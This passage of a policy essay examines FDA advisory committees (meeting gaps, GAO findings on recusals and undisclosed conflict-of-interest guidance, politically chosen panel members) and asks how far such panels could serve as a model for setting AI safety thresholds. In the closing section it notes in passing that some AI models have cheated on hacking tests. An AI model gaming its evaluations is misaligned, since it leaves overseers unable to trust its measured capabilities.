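The fall in the number of meetings was more deliberate. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that he did not think committee meetings on individual drugs were needed, although he later seemed to retreat from the remark. The next drug meeting was on 30 April 2026, after a nine-month gap. The committee voted 6 to 3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug and 7 to 1 in favour of another, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. Two members could have reversed the first result by changing their votes.

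In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner also said that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. These representatives had no vote, at least on the opioid committees, so removing them could not change a vote count there. It could deprive a committee of someone able to explain how a company makes or tests a drug. Academics and doctors are the members whose votes might reflect a financial tie, and outsiders cannot easily assess how the FDA treats them.

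GAO examined 17 meetings of the opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Of 496 invitations, 15 led to recusals, where a member stood aside or the FDA excluded them. The FDA granted one financial waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them appear biased.

The FDA does not publish how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict. It withdrew its guidance in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. The agency agreed with GAO's recommendation to set a date for issuing new guidance. Until it publishes its method, nobody outside the agency can tell whether it treats similar members alike.

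Pressure on a committee can come from politicians as well as drug companies. In July 2026 an FDA committee narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, called the result a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* had reported the week before that FDA staff were worried about conflicts of interest on the panel. FDA regulations let the secretary and the commissioner appoint members outside the usual nomination process, so a rule about company money would not stop a politician from choosing members who already agree with him.

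The agency still planned to keep the committees at the end of September, when it began a nationwide search for members. FDA (2026) asked for nominations of consumer representatives by 15 November and of scientific experts by 30 November.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Q3A works because toxicologists had decades of evidence on how harm depends on dose. An impurity at 0.14 per cent will be the same substance next year, and it does not behave differently when a laboratory measures it. A score on a hacking test is harder to rely on, because developers keep changing their models and some models have cheated. An AI panel could adopt the ICH's procedure fairly easily, but it could not set limits with the confidence behind a figure like 1.0 milligram.

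The gap is clearest in M7, whose drafters could use a large body of animal studies to calculate a dose from a tolerable cancer risk. No comparable evidence exists yet for AI-assisted biological attacks, so an AI panel that set a similarly precise number would mostly be guessing.

The voting studies are limited in a different way, because FDA committees advise on one company's product at a time and it is clear which outcome a member's tie favours. A general rule drafted by an AI panel affects every developer at once, and each may want a strict or a lenient threshold, as the five firms did. Pham-Kanter's finding that ties to several companies were less worrying may not hold for AI panels either. An evaluator who works for all the leading developers has no favourite among them, but may still prefer rules that suit them all.

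Her study would also be hard to repeat for AI. A panel of 20 members that voted on 20 questions a year would need about 39 years to produce as many votes as she analysed. Officials would have to decide which ties to bar without such evidence. But they could publish each member's vote and financial ties from the first meeting, as the FDA largely does in its transcripts. A pattern as strong as the one on the COX-2 committee would then be visible at once.
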